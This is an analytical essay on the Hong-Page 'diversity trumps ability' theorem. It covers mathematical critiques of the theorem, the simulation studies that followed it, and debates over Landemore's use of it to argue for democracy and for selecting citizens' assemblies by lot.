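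Thompson says that the corrected theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. Romaniega tries to show this by removing the random draws. Hong and Page assume that the best solver sometimes fails, and that for every imperfect solution someone in the pool has an improvement. The second assumption almost immediately implies that the whole pool always succeeds, since each improvement leads to a better solution and there are only finitely many. The pool therefore does better than the best solver, who sometimes fails. Romaniega says that calling this a mathematical truth is like calling "if p and q, then p and q" one.

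In his view, the probability theory adds nothing about diversity. It shows only that a long enough series of draws will contain every type needed, which is equally true of drawing coloured stones from a box.

In the conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) reply that every theorem is contained in its premises. Their example is Condorcet's jury theorem, which still surprises most people by showing that voters who are barely better than a coin toss can produce an almost infallible majority. They think the Hong-Page theorem is surprising in the same way, because people commonly expect those who are best at a task to form the best group.

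They are right that a theorem can be worth having even though it follows from its premises. But the comparison with Condorcet's jury theorem does not help them much. If independent voters are each right 51% of the time, it takes about 13,500 of them for the majority to be right 99% of the time, and few people could guess that number without doing the mathematics. Hong and Page's conclusion, by contrast, follows almost directly from their assumption that the pool as a whole has an answer to every difficulty. Romaniega makes a similar point when he calls the comparison unfair.

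By Landemore and Sakai's own summary, the theorem shows that solvers with different skills do better than solvers who all have exactly the same skills, which few defenders of experts would deny. Common sense would be wrong, and the surprise they describe justified, if a random group usually beat a group of the best individuals, but that is a different claim.

Kuehn complains more broadly that Thompson does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. The complaint has some merit. Economists often prove simple theorems to isolate a single mechanism, and a short proof is no defect in such a theorem. Here the mechanism is that a person's usefulness to a group depends on whether she gets stuck where the others do. Stating this precisely has some value, even if the proof takes three lines. But such a theorem does not prove that the mechanism is common or strong, and Page's comparison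 with 1 + 1 = 2 wrongly suggests that it does.

### The problem with copies

The objection about copies is more serious than the objection that the theorem is trivial. Under the first assumption, φ(φ(x)) = φ(x), a second copy of a solver adds nothing to the first. Thompson objects that this rules out any sensible division of labour. She says ten copies of a house-painting algorithm will paint the same wall ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do. Romaniega imagines a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working on a famous unsolved problem. If the assumption held for people, ninety-nine of them would add nothing.

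The assumption leaves out everything a group gains from additional effort, which is most of what a group of similar people gains. Even identical people could split up the work or spend more hours on it. The assumption is defensible in the narrow case where two people have the same ideas in the same order, so the second has nothing to suggest when the first runs out.

The proof also depends on how copies get into the group. In the four-solution example, suppose two places are open and the applicants are one copy of solver 1 and several of solver 2. The best two are a solver 1 and a solver 2, who always succeed together. If many more applicants arrive, including many copies of solver 1, the best two are both solver 1, and their average falls to 3/4. Romaniega finds it odd that an employer who wants the best people does better with fewer applicants to choose from. If the employer refused to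 hire the same type twice, the theorem could fail, because the best group might then contain every type that the random group needs.

Hong and Page anticipated part of this objection. They call the identical solvers "an artifact of the finite version", which they chose because it is simpler. In a more general version, with infinitely many solutions, the best solvers are similar but not necessarily identical. Romaniega replies that this version can also produce copies, because Hong and Page still draw types with replacement. He adds that an extra assumption in the general version makes the best solvers close to the single best one, so Hong and Page assume their similarity instead of deriving it.

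The main idea behind the theorem is that top performers tend to think alike. In the finite version, they become alike only because the pool grows by adding copies of people already in it. If it grew by adding people with new ways of thinking, the proof would not rule out a varied top twenty.

The simulation is better evidence for this idea, because all its searchers are different and the best ones still share many of their steps. But the theorem does not explain the simulation, because Thompson shows that the simulation very probably violates the diversity assumption. When l = 20, a searcher can leave the second-highest of the 2,000 points on the circle only if the highest point is among the next 20, which has about a 1% chance. Otherwise, every searcher in the pool is stuck there. Even a group that used all 20 steps would have about 95 possible stopping points, whereas the theorem allows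 only one.

### A theorem for the other side

Romaniega also proves a rival theorem, in which ability trumps diversity. He keeps the general framework but changes how the group works. Members speak in random order, and each member's change takes effect even if it makes the solution worse. If one member changes a solution and the next speaker changes it back, the group has reached a disagreement and stops there. This theorem doesn't require the group to contain copies of any member.

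In his ability group, nobody ever makes a solution worse. From some solutions, which he calls common knowledge, every member goes directly to the best one. At each of the others, exactly one member can improve the solution and the rest are stuck. His diversity group has far more ideas. From every imperfect solution except one, its members can between them reach all the better solutions. At that one, a single member makes a change for the worse.

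The ability group always reaches the best solution, because the one member who can improve the current solution will eventually get a turn. The diversity group sometimes fails. Suppose the group is at c, and the harmful member changes the solution to b. If the next speaker changes b back to c, they have disagreed, and the group stops at c although d is better. This happens with positive probability, so the diversity group's average is below 1 and the ability group does better.

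Romaniega's theorem is open to the same criticism as Hong and Page's. He gives one group everything it needs to succeed, gives the other a defect, and concludes that the first group does better. His ability group even satisfies Hong and Page's diversity assumption, since someone in it can improve every imperfect solution. He also doesn't show that the difference is large, and it could be tiny if there are thousands of solutions and only one harmful step. He admits that his theorem has no social content and offers it only to show that the choice of assumptions determines which group does better.

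It succeeds at that, and it also identifies an assumption that matters in practice. In Hong and Page's model, nobody ever makes a solution worse, so the group never has to reject a bad idea, whereas the group in Romaniega's model is unable to reject bad ideas. Real groups fall between the two. A colleague with strange ideas does little harm among engine designers who have a test bench, but a committee that cannot test its proposals may adopt her worst one.

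### Two options and very many

Weymark showed in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* that the theorem's assumptions contradict one another when there are only two options. A solver who moves away from the wrong option w must move to the right one, x*, so φ(w) = x*. She never makes a solution worse, so φ(x*) = x* too. She therefore always succeeds, but the theorem assumes that no solver does.

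The contradiction disappears with a third option. Suppose a is worse than b, and b is worse than x*. One solver can improve a but is stuck at b, and another can improve b but is stuck at a. Each sometimes fails alone, but together they always reach x*. A jury that can convict, acquit or convict on a lesser charge could therefore satisfy the assumptions, though this doesn't show that its members complement each other in this way.

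Diversity can still help a group that chooses between two options, but showing this requires a different model. Duijf has developed one for small deliberating groups, based on the sources of evidence available to them. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) models larger elections with two or more options. Each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise follows her own judgment. A group is more diverse the less often its members copy, and its competence is the margin, Δp, by which its members' own judgment favours the correct option over any wrong one.

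Karge compares two changes to such a group: reducing the probability of copying by ε, or increasing the margin of competence by λ. He concludes that the first helps at least as much as the second if

ε ≥ λ(1 − π) ÷ (1 + Δp)

If π is 0.1 and Δp is 0.4, for instance, reducing copying by about 6.4 percentage points raises the guaranteed accuracy as much as adding 10 points of competence. This guarantee covers the worst case, in which the leader supports only wrong options. Copying a reliable leader would do less harm, so independence would then improve accuracy less.

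Marco LiCalzi and Oktay Surucu studied the other extreme, problems with a huge number of possible solutions, in *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* (2012). They give conditions under which two people solve a problem that neither could solve alone, and others under which a team of any size may fail because its members are not creative enough. If people do worse as the number of solutions grows, a mild increase in team size can make up for it. The team has to be larger when members' abilities are positively correlated.

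A simplified calculation shows why adding a few people can help so much. Suppose each member has a one in two chance of being stuck at any given imperfect solution, independently of the others. The probability that all members of a team of 17 are stuck at that solution is 1 in 131,072. If there are 1,000 imperfect solutions, the chance that the whole team is stuck at even one of them is less than 1%. With a million such solutions, a team of 27 keeps the chance below 1%, so a problem a thousand times as large requires only ten more people. But this depends on independence. If nobody in the pool can improve on a particular imperfect solution, a team of any size can get stuck there.

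## When experts do better, and when a mixed group does best

In the Hong-Page simulation, the values on the circle are random, so a heuristic that does well on one landscape has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore consider the best searchers lucky. To test whether random groups also beat real experts, they and other researchers changed the landscape so that ability could carry over from one problem to another. Experts did best on some of these landscapes, and a mixture of experts and random searchers did best on others.

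### Lucky searchers

Grim and colleagues recorded which steps the nine best searchers used on 100 random landscapes. Each searcher uses three of the 12 steps, so a step with no lasting advantage should appear in about 25% of the best searchers. All 12 steps were close to this, at between 20% and 30%.

*Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) tested the searchers more directly by dividing the circle into two halves and comparing each searcher's scores on them. On random landscapes, the score on one half explained only about 1% of the variation in the score on the other.

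They compare these searchers to wine judges. Robert Hodgson slipped several glasses of the same wine into the tastings at the California State Fair. About a tenth of the judges rated it consistently in any one year, but those judges were no more likely than the others to be consistent the next year, so one year's consistency was weak evidence of expertise.

In Hong and Page's comparison, the top scorers at least work on the same landscape they were ranked on. On a new landscape, they would lose their small individual advantage but still have most of their steps in common with each other. Holman and colleagues conclude that the original result is about problems "where there are no real experts".

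### Smoother landscapes

Grim and colleagues made the landscape more predictable by giving random values to only some of the points and joining these with straight lines. For a smoothing factor of x, they gave point 1 a random value, picked a random whole number between 1 and 2x, and placed the next random value that many points further on. If point 1 is worth 20 and the next random value, 80, falls on point 5, then points 2, 3 and 4 are worth 35, 50 and 65. A factor of 0 means the original landscape. With a factor of 5, the random values are about five points apart on average, so a searcher who finds a higher value at the next point can often expect the one after it to be higher still.

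To measure expertise, they generated pairs of landscapes with the same smoothing factor and calculated the correlation between the 1,320 searchers' scores on the first and on the second. The square of this correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set explains. It jumps as soon as the landscape is slightly smooth. Grim and colleagues got almost the same curve when they compared two halves of one landscape, and Holman and colleagues give the figures for that comparison:

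| Smoothing factor | Correlation between halves | Variation explained | Better group of nine in a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1% | Random |
| 1 | 0.78 | 61% | Random |
| 2 | 0.93 | 86% | Random |
| 3 | 0.95 | 90% | Random |
| 4 | 0.96 | 92% | Roughly equal |
| 5 to 20 | 0.92 to 0.96 | 85% to 92% | Best |

On the smoother landscapes, we can identify what the experts know. With a factor of 4, step 1 appears in 99.6% of the best heuristics and step 12 in 96.4%. Step 1 takes a searcher up a slope without overshooting the top, and step 12, the longest available, gives her the best chance of jumping across a valley. Step 2 adds little to step 1 and can carry her past a peak, and she can't simply turn back because searchers move only clockwise.

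With 12 steps and groups of nine, the relay result reverses at a smoothing factor of 4, above which the best searchers do slightly better. At a factor of 6, they average 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the random group averages 0.756. Both scores are far below the 0.93 to 0.95 or so that groups reach on random landscapes. Smoothing makes hills easier to climb, but it also widens the valleys, and no searcher can see more than 12 points ahead. For this reason, Grim and colleagues don't describe smoother landscapes as easier.

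Grim and colleagues suggest that diversity beats ability only where it is doubtful that the best performers are experts. The table doesn't quite support this. At factors of 2 and 3, a searcher's score on one half of the landscape predicts her score on the other about as well as it does at a factor of 20, yet the random group still wins. The top scorers are experts by the paper's definition, but they are also very much alike, and their similarity apparently still hurts the group more than their expertise helps it.

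The result also depends on how many steps the searchers can choose from. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best searchers win the relay when the longest step is 12, but the random group wins when it is 24 or more. Grim and colleagues offer a very rough "rule of three", under which random groups win if the longest step is at least about three times the smoothing factor. They interpret the steps as the methods available for a problem. A group of experts will know most of the useful methods in a field that has few, but experts who all rely on the same few methods leave more untried in a field that has many.

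Larger group sizes give randomly chosen searchers an advantage because they bring more steps. In groups of three, the best searchers outperform them in the vast majority of settings that Holman and colleagues tried.

The tournament has no comparable reversal at a factor of 4. When the longest step is more than about 10, Grim and colleagues find that a tournament gives nine random searchers a strong advantage, and many of the wins that experts had in the relay disappear. This is probably because experts with the same steps often propose the same point, so nine of them may propose only one or two different points in a round. Nine random searchers propose more, and the group needs only one of them to be good.

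### Stairways and strings

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, argue that Hong and Page's task is too simple to show how much ability is worth giving up for diversity. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), they explain that the task's values are random, so a heuristic has no pattern to exploit, and that ten randomly chosen searchers together have all 12 possible steps in nearly half of cases. A group that can try every possible step will do well even against experts whose steps suit the task perfectly.

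Their alternative keeps the random circle but adds a "stairway", a series of points with rising values that a searcher can climb if she has the right steps. Suppose each gap between stairs is 5 or 12 points long. A searcher with steps of 5 and 12 can climb the whole stairway, but one with only the 5 may get stuck at the first gap of 12. Reijula and Kuorikoski make the problem more complex by increasing the number of different steps the stairway requires.

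When the stairway required three steps, one searcher could have all of them, and groups of the best searchers generally did better than random groups. Their lead shrank as the groups grew, because the experts' steps overlapped more and more while the random searchers came closer to having every step. With more than ten members, there was no significant difference. When the stairway required more than three steps and the groups were large, random groups did slightly better. Each searcher had only three steps, so even the best one needed colleagues who had the others.

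In the stairway model, an employer should thus prefer experts for a small team whose problem requires few methods, and variety for a large team whose problem requires many. But like the original model, it gives every searcher exactly three steps. Holman and colleagues mention giving some searchers longer heuristics as a possible extension.

Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an older model by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions, written as 1s and 0s. A heuristic consists of "flips", each of which reverses the decisions at certain positions. For example, flipping the last position changes 101 to 100. Every string has a random value, and searchers keep a change only if it raises the value.

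With strings of 20 decisions, the best groups and random groups showed no systematic difference when searches started from random strings and the order of the flips varied. The best groups outperformed the random groups when they started from the same string and used their flips in the same order as in the individual tests. In that case, each of the best groups worked on the same task its members had done well on individually, so their success did not have to carry over to a new one.

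Reijula and Kuorikoski attribute the missing diversity effect to how flips combine. Making the same flip twice restores the original string, so a searcher with four flips can reach at most 2⁴ = 16 strings, including her starting point. On the circle, she can repeat a step of 5 and keep reaching new points.

This explains why individuals don't get far, but it is less convincing for groups. Each additional independent flip doubles the number of strings a group can reach, so a group with 20 independent flips could in principle reach all 1,048,576. Another possible explanation, which they do not test, is that the best searchers have less in common in this model than on the circle. There are more than a million ways to flip some of 20 positions, compared with 12 steps on the circle, so two good searchers may seldom share a flip. The best group would then be about as diverse as the random one.

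Reijula and Kuorikoski also used the string model to count how often a new member improved the result by more than the previous member had. The third member did so in 23% of cases, and the eighth in only 12%. A later member can still supply a missing idea, but on average each new member adds less than the one before.

### Mixing experts and random searchers

An employer hiring twenty people can mix experts with random applicants. Holman and colleagues tested groups of nine with every mixture of random searchers and top scorers, from all random to all top-scoring. They also tested a maximum-diversity group, built to have the greatest possible coverage.

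On the original random landscape, the most diverse group did best and the group of nine top scorers did worst. Groups with up to three top scorers did about as well as the fully random group, but each additional top scorer lowered the result. Here, as Landemore argues, a group can improve even when its members are worse on average.

The group of maximum diversity stayed ahead up to a smoothing factor of 2 in a relay and 3 in a tournament. On smoother landscapes, both it and the fully random group did poorly. A single expert made a large difference there, and in most settings any group with one did better than the group of maximum diversity. Even on the random landscape, including one top scorer among eight random searchers did not worsen the group's performance.

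The best mixture on the smoother landscapes depended on the procedure. In a relay, groups with more experts generally did better, but the best groups still included one or two random searchers. In a tournament, mixed groups did best, and nine experts did worse than nine random searchers.

Landemore and Sakai put the best share of random members at 10 to 20% in a relay and 50 to 70% in a tournament, while a table in the same draft gives 10% and 55%. In a group of nine, these figures differ by at most one member. The table corresponds to one random member (11%) in a relay and five (56%) in a tournament, and the ranges allow for one more in each case (22% and 67%). Holman and colleagues report that one or two random members work best in the relay. For the tournament, they say only that mixed groups do best, so the roughly even split is Landemore and Sakai's reading of their results.

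The two procedures probably favour different mixtures because a relay group builds on every improvement, even one that leads to a poor local peak, while a tournament group drops a weak suggestion if anyone has a better one. In a tournament, a random member therefore does little harm, and a ninth expert who proposes the same point as the other eight adds nothing.

For the engine designers, this would mean that a firm should hire mostly experts if each designer hands her work on to the next. If everyone instead proposes changes to the same design and the firm tests them all, it can use more people with unusual methods. But even the random members of these groups can immediately recognize a better design.

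### Misunderstandings and missing skills

In the simulations described so far, members always understand one another perfectly. *Does (Mis)communication Mitigate the Upshot of Diversity?* (Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer, 2023) adds errors to the communication between nine searchers. It covers several patterns of error, and misunderstandings that arise because members think differently. Besides the relay and the tournament, it tests a hybrid in which subgroups work as relays and then compete.

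On random landscapes, the random groups still did better with all three procedures. According to Landemore and Sakai's summary, the best searchers did better in the relay on moderately and highly predictable landscapes. In the tournament and the hybrid, random groups did slightly better at moderate predictability, and the two groups did equally well at high predictability.

An error can do more damage in a relay, because a designer who misreads the drawing she receives builds on her mistake and passes it on. In a tournament, the misread design competes with other proposals, and the group will probably discard it. Hankins and colleagues warn that a way of working that helps in one setting can be counterproductive in another. Whether a team benefits from its diversity depends on how complex the problem is, how many approaches are available, how members represent the problem and how they work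 together. Each of these factors changes the effect of the others.

Communication matters even more when nobody can do the whole job alone. *Role of Diversity in Team Performance* (Kiss, preprint, April 2026) simulates ten managers with seven tasks. Each task requires work in nine functions, such as marketing, manufacturing and sales. A manager does the parts of her task she has the skills for. She can then hand the task only to a colleague whose skills are similar enough to hers.

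Ten specialists in the same function completed only one part of each task. Replacing some of them with specialists in other functions didn't help until Kiss let different specialists hand tasks to one another. Teams with more varied specialists then did better.

Kiss then simulated managers with a wider range of skills and measured how evenly their strongest skills were spread across the nine functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team had all the necessary skills, moving from 0 to 1 lowered the share of completed work by 12 to 13 percentage points. The managers had less in common and handed over fewer tasks. When the team was very weak in some functions, the same move raised the share by about 3 points. The p-value for this increase was 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is safer to conclude that variety stopped doing harm than that it helped.

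The breadth of each manager's own skills had a much larger effect. Replacing single-skill managers with managers who were equally good at everything raised the share of completed work by 50 to 64 percentage points. Each manager's total skill was the same in both cases, so the generalists were slower than specialists at any one function.

Kiss suggests that the results may explain why one study of real management teams found that variety in members' strongest skills hurt performance, while another found that it helped. Two teams can score the same on such variety even though only one has someone competent in every function. Kiss therefore proposes separately measuring how evenly a team's combined skills cover the functions. Like Singer's coverage, this measure depends on what the group as a whole can do, not on how much its members differ.

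### How far the models agree

Landemore and Sakai's 2024 draft is a systematic review of this work. They searched the Scopus database for everything published up to December 2023 that cited Hong and Page's article or Page's book on diversity, and found 2,662 separate records. Of these, 642 mentioned models or simulations in the title or abstract, and 52 met the criteria for closer study. Landemore and Sakai added five works by hand, selected the ten that replicated the original model or analysed it mathematically, and compared these ten with Hong and Page's article.

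Seven of the ten are simulation studies. Four of these include more predictable landscapes, and a fifth, the later paper by Reijula and Kuorikoski, repeats the stairway results. The table gives Landemore and Sakai's classification of the results.

| Study and procedure | Low predictability | Moderate predictability | High predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim and colleagues, relay | Random | Best | Best |
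| Grim and colleagues, tournament | Random | Mixed results | Best |
| Holman and colleagues, relay | Random | Mostly experts | Mostly experts |
| Holman and colleagues, tournament | Random | About half and half | About half and half |
| Reijula and Kuorikoski, stairway relay | Random | No difference | Best, slightly |
| Hankins and colleagues, relay | Random | Best | Best |
| Hankins and colleagues, tournament or hybrid | Random | Random, slightly | No difference |

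Landemore and Sakai conclude that diverse groups do better than high-ability groups when predictability is low, and that high-ability groups tend to do better when it is high. The first half has stronger support. All seven simulation studies found this advantage for diverse groups in some version of the circle model. It also held in a version where subgroups searched first and then sent representatives to report their results to a second body. Landemore and Sakai acknowledge that the string model is the exception.

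The second half holds mainly for relays. The experts' one tournament win in the last column is doubtful as a general result. Grim and colleagues report a strong advantage for random groups in tournaments when the longest step is more than about 10, and Holman and colleagues found that nine experts did especially badly in tournaments on smooth landscapes. The experts' win can therefore apply only to part of the range Grim and colleagues tested, probably the part with few available steps.

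The columns also combine studies that varied different features of the problem. Grim and colleagues varied the smoothness of the landscape, while Reijula and Kuorikoski varied the number of steps needed to climb a stairway, so a "moderate" problem in one study has no exact counterpart in the other. Predictability alone also does not determine which group does better, since a larger group or a longer list of available steps can reverse the result on equally smooth landscapes.

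Landemore and Sakai argue that agreement among several models protects against the peculiarities of any one of them. Agreement protects only to the extent that the models are independent, and these are closely related. Grim, Singer and their collaborators wrote four of the seven simulation studies, and the smoothing results of Grim and colleagues overlap with those of Holman and colleagues. By Landemore and Sakai's account, Hankins and colleagues also used Singer's version of the model, so five of the seven studies share it. Reijula and Kuorikoski wrote the other two. A feature the models share, such as one-way movement around a circle, could distort nearly all the results in the same way.

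Wallrich's *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers* (2022) is a replication from outside these teams and is not among the ten. It supports Hong and Page's finding, but only "most of the time", a qualification included in its full title. It too replicates their model, so it can reveal mistakes in the code but cannot show that people search as the model assumes.

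## Landemore's step from the model to politics, and the objections

The models contain no voters, parties or laws, so Landemore needs further premises to reach a conclusion about democracy. These premises concern the kind of problems politics deals with and where different ways of thinking come from. Most objections to her argument target these premises.

### The argument in steps

Romaniega complains that Landemore never lists her premises. Put together from her articles, the argument is roughly this:

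1. Political problems are hard, and a country can't foresee which ones it will face.
2. Nobody can therefore tell in advance whose way of thinking will help.
3. When a group searches for solutions, its cognitive diversity matters more than its members' ability.
4. More people bring more ways of thinking.
5. In deliberation, the better argument wins and bad proposals drop out.
6. A group that includes everyone will therefore usually find better solutions than a group of the most able. Where not everyone can take part, a group chosen by lot will do better than one chosen for ability.

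For the second premise, Landemore draws on the sophist Protagoras, who tells Socrates that the Athenians listen only to carpenters and engineers when planning a building or a warship, but let anyone speak about the public good. She takes this to mean that on some questions, the only expert anyone can identify beforehand is the group itself. She gives the same answer to people who would fill an assembly with experts from several fields, since their plan works only if they know in advance which fields will matter.

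She supports the fourth premise with everyday observations. People are born with different talents and have different experiences, so she thinks it safe to assume they approach problems differently. People who trained in the same school and trade tend to think alike, so selecting the most able is likely to reduce variety. Adding people is the easiest way to increase it. She grants that larger groups won't always be more diverse, but finds it more plausible that diversity rises with size than that it falls.

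Millions of people can't deliberate together, so Landemore accepts that a large society needs representatives. In her conference paper *Democratic Reason* (2009, revised 2011), she thought that choosing them by lot would probably be unfeasible and that elections might have to do as a second best. In the version published in 2012, she recommends lotteries without this reservation. She prefers a plain lottery to one that draws fixed numbers from different sections of the population, because she doubts that anyone can define the right sections. She still argues for rule by ordinary citizens in her book *Politics Without Politicians* (2026).

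The conference paper also describes the turning points in *Twelve Angry Men*, Landemore's main illustration of how deliberation works. A juror who grew up in a slum explains that nobody would use a switchblade the way the jury had assumed. Later, someone asks about the red marks on a key witness's nose. The jurors realise that she normally wears glasses but left them off in court out of vanity, and that they can't trust her account of what she saw.

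The film illustrates the second premise well, since nobody selecting a jury would have thought to seek someone who knew about knife fights. But it doesn't support the third, because it has no second jury of more able people to compare with the first. A jury that included a forensic pathologist might have noticed the problem with the knife on the first day.

### Page's conditions and the theorem's assumptions

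Landemore takes the third premise from the diversity-trumps-ability theorem. She relies on the four informal conditions in Page's book on diversity instead of the formal assumptions in the original article. Romaniega compares the two:

| Page's condition | Landemore's rendering | What the theorem assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No individual always finds the best solution | The problem is hard enough to need a group | The same |
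| Each solver's local optima fit in a list, so all solvers are "smart" | Members are relatively smart, and their local optima are not too low | No solver makes a solution worse |
| Every solution except the best is a local optimum for only some of the solvers | The best solution is the only local optimum that all members share | Someone in the pool can improve every imperfect solution |
| The pool is large, and the team is more than a handful | The same, so that a random team is more diverse than a team of the best | One can keep drawing until the random team has everyone it needs and the other team consists of copies of the best solver |

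Of Page's four conditions, the second differs most from the theorem. Romaniega imagines a solver who turns every proposal into the worst possible one. She always stops at the same solution, so her list of local optima is very short and she counts as "smart" under Page's condition. The formal theorem excludes her because she makes solutions worse, but Page's four conditions don't. They also leave out the assumptions that there is a single best solver and that copies of a solver add nothing.

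Landemore's version assumes that citizens are relatively smart, which the theorem doesn't require. The theorem allows very weak members, including some who never improve anything, as long as every imperfect solution can be improved by someone in the pool. But she does need to assume that citizens never make a proposal worse, or at least that the group always notices when they do, and her version leaves this out. This assumption is much harder to believe of a parliament or a citizens' assembly.

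Landemore calls the conditions "not utterly demanding" in a passage that Romaniega quotes. The third is demanding, however, because for every flawed policy there must be someone who can improve it. A whole nation may meet this condition, but the 150 people in an assembly are less likely to.

On the fourth condition, Page explains that with a pool of only 15 people, the best ten should outperform a random ten, because the best ten "cannot help but be diverse". Landemore thinks that a large pool makes the random team diverse, and she compares this with James Madison's argument in the *Federalist Papers* that a republic needs many candidates for office. Romaniega points out that in the proof, the pool's size instead ensures that the best team consists of copies of the same problem solver.

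Romaniega is right about the proof, but Page's remark about small pools is still sensible. Any two groups of ten drawn from the same 15 people share at least five members, so a random choice can't add much variety. A government that needs ten reactor inspectors and has 15 qualified applicants should therefore probably hire the best ten.

### Do numbers trump ability?

From the third and fourth premises, Landemore derives what she calls the "Numbers Trump Ability Theorem". It holds that the number of people in a deliberating group matters most to the group's intelligence. Despite the name, it is not a theorem. Landemore and Sakai acknowledge that she never formalised or tested it, and that Hong and Page haven't proved it either.

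The name covers two different claims. One is that adding people improves a group. A weak version is easy to prove in Hong and Page's framework. If the original members search until they are stuck and the newcomers continue from there, the enlarged group can't end up with a worse solution than the original one, since nobody makes a solution worse. But this is equally true if the newcomers are experts, so it gives no reason to prefer ordinary people.

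The other claim is that a large group of ordinary people beats a smaller group of more able ones. Landemore's argument depends on it, because she says that wide participation is a safer choice than a handful of the "best and brightest". As a general rule, the claim is false even in the models. In the four-solution example, a hundred people of types 1 and 3 get stuck at b as often as solver 1 does alone, while a team of just solvers 1 and 2 always succeeds. In Hong and Page's simulation with steps of up to 12, only ten random searchers (94.53) did better than twenty of the best (93.78).

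Landemore could reply that numbers matter only as a way to get diversity, and that she is assuming other things equal. It then becomes important how quickly diversity grows with numbers. If each member knows a random share q of the useful methods, a group of n people will on average know this share of them:

coverage = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 15%, as it is for searchers with three of 20 steps, ten people cover about 80% of the methods, twenty cover 96%, and forty cover 99.8%, so going from forty people to forty million adds almost nothing. If political problems were like this, the argument would justify a varied committee but not universal participation.

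A larger assembly helps more when the useful knowledge is rare. An assembly of 150 people chosen by lot is almost certain to include someone with a background that one citizen in 20 shares. If one in 100 shares it, the chance is 78%, and if one in 1,000 does, it is only 14%. A lottery is therefore a reliable way to include people with common experiences, such as renting a home or caring for a parent, but a poor way to include people with specialised knowledge, so an assembly that needs a specialist has to look for one.

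Landemore and Sakai find support for the numbers claim in several of the simulation studies, where random groups improved relative to groups of the best searchers as group size increased. These results support the idea behind the claim, but the studies compared groups of equal size. They show that diversity becomes more valuable as groups grow, not that a large ordinary group beats a small able one. Landemore and Sakai also cite a finding by Grim and colleagues about larger pools of heuristics, but this concerns the number of methods available for a problem rather than the number of people working on it.

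Adding a person to a group can make the average of its members' judgments less accurate. The two people who guessed that a 1,000-pound ox weighed 940 and 1,100 pounds had an average that was wrong by only 20 pounds. If a third person guesses 1,600, the variance of the guesses rises from 6,400 to about 79,000, so the group is far more diverse by this measure, but its average rises to 1,213 and its error grows more than tenfold. Romaniega makes this point against Landemore's statement that one more unit of diversity reduces a group's error as much as one more unit of ability. In the formula, that is true only if everything else stays the same, and a newcomer usually changes both diversity and ability.

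Landemore also mentions a limit on the diversity of large electorates. In her example, some voters judge a presidential candidate on social issues and others on economic ones, so they tend to make different mistakes. As the electorate grows, though, voters may run out of new qualities to consider. They may also look at charisma and foreign policy, but probably not at what kind of dog the candidate has. Millions of voters may therefore judge candidates in only a handful of different ways.

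### What a model can say about politics

Landemore and Sakai list Paul Quirk, a political scientist, among the critics who deny that the model applies to the real world. In his view, we can learn practically nothing from computer experiments about how political bodies decide. One reason to take this objection seriously is that real groups can draw on knowledge their members lack. A searcher in the simulation always uses the same three steps, but a committee of economists can invite an epidemiologist, commission a study or copy a policy from another country, and a citizens' assembly can question economists. The initial composition of a group therefore probably matters less in politics than in the model.

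Landemore and Sakai reply that the critics misunderstand what models are for. They say idealised models help explain how something could work, and compare such models to fables and proofs of concept. In a text that Romaniega quotes, Landemore also says her argument is useful even if it doesn't explain how actual democracies work, because it provides a benchmark for seeing where they fall short and how to redesign them.

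This is a good defence of the model, but not of her conclusion. She claims that democracy does better on most political problems, and a proof of concept can't show how often something happens. Page is more careful. Landemore and Sakai quote him as saying that it would be impossible to prove that diverse groups always outperform groups of the best individuals, and that he and Hong only identified conditions under which they do.

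The benchmark could also mislead reformers. If a committee has no reliable way to tell good proposals from bad, adding 100 members makes it more like the model in one respect but may lead it to adopt more bad proposals. Reformers would have to check which of the model's other conditions an institution already meets to know whether making it more like the model would help.

### Would the premises favour epistocracy?

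Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that diversity helps, but denies that this favours democracy. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?*, he notes that Landemore claims to show that democracy beats any non-democratic procedure, so she would have to show that it beats even a system that excludes only the least informed 5% of citizens from voting. But she compares democracy mainly with rule by a small elite. According to Brennan, the theorem implies that five million heads are often better than two, but not that 200 million are better than 195 million. An epistocrat can accept the theorem and propose a large, diverse body of competent voters, as Brennan does.

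Brennan adds that diversity helps only if people have reasonably good ways of interpreting the world, and he thinks most voters don't. Here he conflates two of Hong and Page's results. He describes the theorem as showing that diversity counts as much as individual accuracy, which fits their result about averaging predictions, where bad judgments can make the group's prediction worse. In a search, a bad idea does no harm if the others can recognise it as bad. But Brennan wants to restrict voting, which Landemore herself treats as a prediction, so his point still applies to that part of her argument.

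It's less clear that Brennan's 5% rule would achieve much. Suppose 95% of voters are each right 52% of the time on a question with two options, while the least informed 5% are right only 40% of the time. The average voter is then right 51.4% of the time. If millions of people vote and their errors are independent, the majority is practically certain to be right whether or not the 5% take part. Now suppose the better-informed voters are right only 50.3% of the time. With the other 5% included, the average falls to 49.8%, and the majority is practically certain to be wrong. On Condorcet's assumptions, the rule makes a big difference only when the average voter's chance of being right is very close to 50%.

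The rule could also reduce diversity if the excluded voters have experiences that few others share. For example, a test of political knowledge might exclude many people who have been homeless, and they may know things about housing policy that other voters don't. An epistocrat could answer that these people could still speak, so their ideas would remain part of the search. That may be true in principle, but politicians have less reason to listen to people who can't vote.

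In his 2021 debate book with Landemore, Brennan proposes, according to Landemore and Sakai, to replace voting with a simulation of popular preferences augmented with experts' beliefs. This system would not exclude anyone for ignorance, so the objection that exclusion loses perspectives is weaker against it. But the simulation can only choose among options that someone has already proposed, so it cannot replace the deliberation in which, on Landemore's account, people find new ones.

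Ancell (2016), in *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*, argues that Hong and Page's results count against Landemore. They don't show that democracy is better than every alternative, and he thinks they suggest that at least some non-democratic procedures would do better. In Hong and Page's own hiring story, for example, the employer chooses twenty varied people to solve a problem but doesn't give them control of the company. A benevolent dictator could similarly appoint a diverse council, take its advice and never hold an election. The model shows who should take part in the search, but not who should have power.

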